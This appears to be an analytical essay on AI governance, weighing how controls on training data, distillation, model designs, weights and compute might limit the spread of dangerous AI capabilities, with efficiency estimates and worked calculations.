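| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

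The scores for the predecessor and the rival come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and removing the data lowered it by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain.

This did much less than the biology filter, partly because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Abilities are very hard to remove from a model that has learned them. Another reason is the difference in subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Someone who understands how programs work can often find the flaws in them, so a model trained to write and repair software will learn much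 of what it needs to attack it. Removing all of that would have meant giving up the programming skill that Moonshot wanted to sell.

Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company says its model stayed behind both a rival open model and the best closed ones. Such a rule allows more capable releases whenever another developer releases a stronger model, even if the existing level of capability is already dangerous.

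The same report describes a Chinese government proposal from that month to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and to restrict AI tools that find security flaws. For hacking, controlling the tools and the technology behind them is probably more practical than controlling the training data, because models can learn so much of the skill from ordinary code.

### Data that models make

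A developer that cannot get human-made data can often have a model generate data instead. The developer might create thousands of programming problems, have the model attempt each one many times, run the programs and keep those that work. Developers also build simulated tools and customers so that models can practise office tasks. Caputo observes that this makes data another use of computing power, because a company with enough chips can produce more of it.

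Generating synthetic data depends on being able to check the answers. A computer can run a program or verify a calculation in moments, but checking a claim about how a virus behaves may take a laboratory months. Programming is also one of the areas where Caputo saw models improving fastest. Synthetic data therefore substitutes well for programming exercises but poorly for new biological measurements.

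Developers can also get training data through distillation, which means sending someone else's model a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Some do this openly. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, developers can run it on their own computers, where no supplier can count the answers or refuse to provide them.

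Owners of closed models can refuse to let others train on their models' outputs, and the largest disputes concern developers accused of doing so anyway. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic had earlier complained publicly about roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Forkast.

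Even modest use of that many accounts adds up. If each asked 100 questions a day and received answers of 1,000 tokens, together they would collect

24,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 2.4 billion tokens a day,

about eight times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their whole attempt to restore biological knowledge. A limit on each account would not help much, because the buyer could open more accounts.

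The evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable is partly indirect. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. In British and American government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Distillation could produce such a gap if Fable refused to help with hacking, since a student model learns only from the answers it receives. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites supporting research from 2025, in which a new model trained on the outputs of a model with suppressed dangerous knowledge did as well as one trained only on harmless data.

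But K3 may have had less security training. With more reinforcement learning, its successor scored 90.5% on Moonshot's own hacking test a few months later. K3's weak result is consistent with distillation but poor evidence for it.

Sellers of closed models have tightened access. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, citing distillation as one reason. A seller can also verify identities, look for groups of accounts sending similar questions, or hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model.

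Limits on the sale of model answers are much like the checks on a chemical sale, because the few companies that sell the best models' answers count every token and can turn a customer away. But a buyer keeps the answers it has already collected and can use them to train any number of models. Strict limits also burden honest customers, since a business that asks a model a million questions about its invoices may look much like one that is copying the model.

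### Graded access to biological data

Controls are most likely to work on data that nobody has published yet. A graded system for biological data could leave nearly all of it open, have users register for some collections, and keep the most hazardous results on secure computers where only vetted researchers could work with them. Caputo thinks existing arrangements for sensitive nuclear and biological research show that some version of this might be possible.

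Parts of such a system exist on a small scale. Researchers have to apply for the 24,453 biology documents, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the material their filter removed. They also suggest that a company running a closed model could train it without the hazardous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when answering a trusted user. This relies on the same ability that they found weakens filtering, which is that a model can use information it is given even if it never learned it in training. The company could also withdraw access later, which it could not do if the knowledge were in weights that people had downloaded.

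A dataset is suited to precursor-style regulation if it is specific to one danger. Restricting measurements of what makes a particular pathogen more dangerous would affect a limited group of scientists, whereas restricting computer code would affect everyone who writes software. But some of those scientists would be working on vaccines, and delays in approving their access to the data would slow that work.

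The data also has to be hard to reproduce. Restricting a collection of published papers would stop only people who cannot afford to assemble it again. Restricting results that took a specialised laboratory years to obtain would stop far more people, although a government with its own laboratories might repeat the work.

The number of holders matters even more, because one leak ends the control. If *n* institutions hold the data and each has a probability *p* of leaking it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for *T* years is

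(1 − *p*)<sup>*nT*</sup>,

assuming that the risks are independent. With a 1% yearly risk, three institutions have a 74% chance of keeping the data secret for ten years. Thirty institutions have a 5% chance. Each laboratory admitted to the scheme makes the research go faster and the secret less safe.

A model can leak data too. Gupta and colleagues point out that large models memorise some of their training data and are more likely to memorise unusual items than typical ones. Hazardous measurements would be unusual in almost any collection. If a vetted researcher trained a model on them and published the weights, others might be able to extract some of the measurements. The terms of access would therefore have to cover any model trained on the data as well as the files.

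Timing is the biggest difference from chemicals. A government that is late to control a precursor can still stop the next shipment, but a rule made after a laboratory publishes a hazardous dataset comes too late. Funders and laboratories would need to decide before an experiment begins whether they can publish its results, perhaps using a list of sensitive kinds of work like the INCB's watch list of chemicals.

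## Model designs, and how they reduce the inputs needed

A model design, like a dataset, is information that anyone can copy once its owner publishes it. A better design lets developers build an equally capable model with fewer chips, so unregulated designs can weaken controls on chips, rented computing and power.

A model's design is its architecture (how its calculations fit together) and its training method. A skilled team can often reconstruct a design from a research paper, but nobody can work out a model's weights from its design without repeating the training. Kimi K3.1 Pro's roughly 3 trillion weights would take up about 3 terabytes at one byte each.

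### Encryption as a precedent

The US government has tried to restrict designs before. In 1977 a National Security Agency employee warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing new encryption methods might break arms-export law. The inventors of RSA, one such method, published it the following year anyway.

American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon until the 1990s. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, so anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the software. The government largely gave up these controls in 2000.

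They did have some effect. For years American companies sold weakened versions of their products abroad, so many ordinary users had poor encryption, but anyone determined to get strong encryption still could.

Weights are much bulkier than code. Printing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at 1,000 numbers to a page would take 3 billion pages, but an exporter today would send them over the internet. American courts may have to decide whether publishing weights is a form of speech, as they did for encryption code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

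### The withdrawn control on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export control category for the weights of closed models. The rule left out open-weight models, so a company would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign buyer but not to publish them.

Companies and allied governments protested the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not be enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule also removed the category for weights.

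The Diffusion Rule is poor evidence on whether a control on weights could work, because nobody ever enforced it. The rule also covered much more than weights. Caputo notes that it would have limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met demanding security requirements.

### Keeping designs and weights secret

A company can protect a training method by not publishing it, but usually not for long. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Researchers talk to one another and change jobs, and knowing that something is possible encourages rivals to try it.

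An employee can remember a method but not the 3 trillion numbers that make up a model's weights. A company can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Copying 3 terabytes of weights takes under seven hours at a gigabit a second, but 28 days at 10 megabits a second. The slower connection could still carry about 300,000 tokens of answers a second, at four bytes each. Limiting the connection would not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

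Few companies have weights worth guarding this closely. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. A government could inspect security at a handful of firms, much as it could monitor the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory.

Inputs are therefore easier to control than published designs, but not always easier than weights that a company keeps private. Once the weights are published, the company can no longer control them, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

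### Effective compute

Researchers measure how much a better design saves with the idea of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a new method halves the computation needed for some ability, efficiency has doubled, and the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the physical compute needed for a fixed ability falls to a tenth in

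ln 10 / ln *g* years.

When efficiency triples each year, this takes about 2.1 years. A capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would then need 10<sup>25</sup> in early 2029.

This makes a fixed cap, such as the American limit on rented computing, less restrictive over time. A data centre at that limit, with the equivalent of 760 H100s, would now need about ten and a half years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It could train a model of the same ability in about one year if it started 2.1 years from now. A developer that now needs 43 such data centres to finish in 90 days would then need only five.

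Designs that need fewer inputs also affect reporting rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that to detect training to a given level of ability, inspectors must monitor more and more computing over time, or monitor a great deal from the start.

### Estimates of efficiency growth

The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The estimate is highly uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026, gives it a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

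One way to measure gains in efficiency is to pick a level of ability and see how fast the compute used by models that reached it fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for many levels and averages the results, using weights based on the author's judgement. A few unusual models can distort such estimates. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute and came out a month later, which would imply efficiency grows by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million, a year.

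Other researchers fit a statistical model to ability, compute and release date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and checks its result against individual AI models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, but it relies on only two families of AI models to estimate how much extra compute helps. Researchers who use statistical models often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption could make one of its estimates up to nine times too high.

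Researchers can also compare old and new methods directly by training small models with each, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) does. Its lead author, Hans Gundlach of MIT, also estimated progress in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holding data and model size fixed.

| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to fall to 10<sup>25</sup> |
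|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1 year |
| MIRI, catching up to an existing ability | 60 times | 7 months |

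Ho's best guess of 10 has an 80% range of 2 to 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running open models, though this measures efficiency in use rather than in training.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The lowest excludes gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. Higher ones can include gains from data generated by stronger models. A regulator should probably give more weight to estimates that count everything, because a developer trying to get around a cap would use better data and other companies' models as well as better algorithms.

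### Gains that depend on scale

Small developers may benefit much less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over a decade (2.25 times a year) for models near the frontier, but perhaps only 20 times (1.35 times a year) for models trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute.

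If this is right, a cap on compute also slows efficiency gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that past gains would have been much smaller if developers had not kept using more compute. However, the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the estimate for 10<sup>23</sup> extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. Even under a cap, a frontier developer would have far more compute than these experiments used, so it could benefit from most of the gains already found.

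### The comparison with fentanyl

Drug enforcement has the same problem when traffickers switch to a stronger drug. Fentanyl is about 50 times as potent as heroin by weight, so about a fiftieth as much provides the same number of doses. If a crackdown forces a trafficker to switch from 50 kilograms of heroin to 2 kilograms of fentanyl, the weight falls by 96% but the number of doses roughly doubles.

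Officials who counted only kilograms would mistake smaller quantities for success, as would a regulator who counted only FLOP. Smaller quantities are also easier to hide, whether in a parcel or an ordinary data centre.

When fentanyl became scarce in 2023 and 2024, dealers diluted it, which lowered its potency. A shortage of chips doesn't make AI development less efficient in the same way, because developers keep the methods they have learned and have more reason to look for better ones.

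### How far open-weight models lag

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the training that produced it. According to Ansari, a developer could stay below a training threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of it or expanding it.

How soon this makes a frontier ability widely available depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

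Other measures show longer delays. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both estimate the delay in hacking ability. AISI's figures are reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

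| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Overall ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Overall ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, AISI's analysis (The Decoder) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |

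The true lag is probably longer than the estimated three months. Open models do better on public tests, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The lag has also varied. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* calls Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-70B the first open model to approach the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

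Even a lag of several months is useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to protect their systems before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Defenders need that time. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

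In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) argues that sharing models openly helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite having much less compute. If a government limits one developer's chips, that developer may therefore still be able to use models that others have trained and shared.

### Training across many sites

Better methods can also make it easier to split a training run among distant sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes, instead of combining them after every step.

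Consider the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, split between two sites with a 100-gigabit connection. At two bytes per parameter, sending one set of changes takes

(4 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 8) / 10<sup>11</sup> = 64 seconds.

If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after each one, the chips spend 86% of their time waiting. Exchanging changes only every 500 steps cuts this to just over 1%. The model may learn slightly less from each step, because the sites' copies of it drift apart between exchanges.

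In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar approach to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers across three continents. That model was a fortieth the size of the one in the example, so the run is weak evidence that frontier training could work over such distances. Large companies with fast private connections between a few sites have a much easier task.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes each one smaller and harder to notice, but doesn't reduce the total number of chips needed, so controls on chip sales can still work. Rules based on the size of a single building work less well unless, like the November rule, they count linked sites together. The two kinds of progress also reinforce each other, since a more efficient run needs fewer sites.

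### AI systems that do AI research

Efficiency could grow faster if AI systems take over more of the research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found signs of this in the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026. But this is one project, and more code does not necessarily mean better training methods.

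Whether such progress accelerates itself depends on how much efficiency increases with research effort. If doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>, a value of *r* above 1 could produce runaway progress, as better AI systems do more research and improve faster still. Estimates of *r* range from below 1 to above it. Many also leave out growth in training compute, so they may attribute too much of the efficiency gain to research effort.

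AI systems that do research also need chips, so a cap on chips would slow a developer's automated research as well as its training. Developers without a cap would gain the most from automated research, but a capped developer could use their new methods once they were published or others worked them out.

### "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth"

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case against relying on compute controls. It argues that extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements, so developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models even if rich companies keep spending far more.

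They measure a model by its "loss", which is how badly it predicts the next token of text. With training compute *C*, the loss is

*L* = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7.

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. The model compares two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. For both, hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper and algorithms get 2.8 times more efficient each year. The small developer's budget stays the same, while the large one's grows by a factor of 3.57 each year.

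| Years after the start | Large developer's advantage in compute | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | About 340,000 times | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the large developer's advantage in compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large developers are well ahead a "governance window", in which rules can target a few companies and safety researchers can study powerful models before everyone has them. They conclude that limits on compute alone may not keep frontier abilities from spreading, and that regulators may also need to consider data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

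Their own evidence is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best have moved closer to the best models overall. But when they used the number of parameters as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

The argument also depends on the assumption that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could teach models new skills, and that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability. In a contest such as hacking, being slightly better than the opponent may matter a lot. Gundlach's later work on scale weakens the assumption that a $1,000 model gains as much from new algorithms as a frontier model does.

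### Efficiency gains for the biggest developers

Ho makes a different objection in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. If two developers use equally efficient methods, the one with ten times as much physical compute also has ten times as much effective compute. Better methods help a smaller developer catch up only if they help it more than they help its larger rival.

Ho considers three ways smaller developers might make up for having less compute. They could invent better methods, but large developers can test more ideas and pay higher salaries. They could copy large developers' methods, but large developers can copy theirs too, and a new training run may take another three months. Distillation looks more promising, and Ho guesses that it could make up for having several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

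A cap can therefore delay a developer even if it cannot stop it for good. Suppose two developers start level and efficiency triples each year for both. One increases its physical compute fivefold each year, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the models that use the most compute. The other has to stay at its present level. The first developer's effective compute grows 15 times a year and the second's grows 3 times. What the first can do after *T* years, the second can do after

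*T* × ln 15 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5*T* years.

The capped developer would take almost five years to reach an ability that the leader reaches in two. If efficiency grew tenfold each year for both, the capped developer would take about 3.4 years, halving the delay.

Chinese developers have lagged by less than this example might suggest, but they have not been limited to a fixed amount of compute. They have rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and, according to their American rivals, trained on the answers of American models.

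The two arguments are compatible, because a richer developer can keep its advantage in effective compute while that advantage becomes less useful for many tasks. For a danger that appears at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the key date is when the capped developer reaches that level, however far ahead the leader is by then.

To keep a developer below such a level, a government would have to lower the cap as efficiency rose. After two years, the cap would have to be a ninth of its original size if efficiency tripled each year, or a hundredth if efficiency grew tenfold each year. A regulator cannot determine from current estimates which of these schedules to follow.
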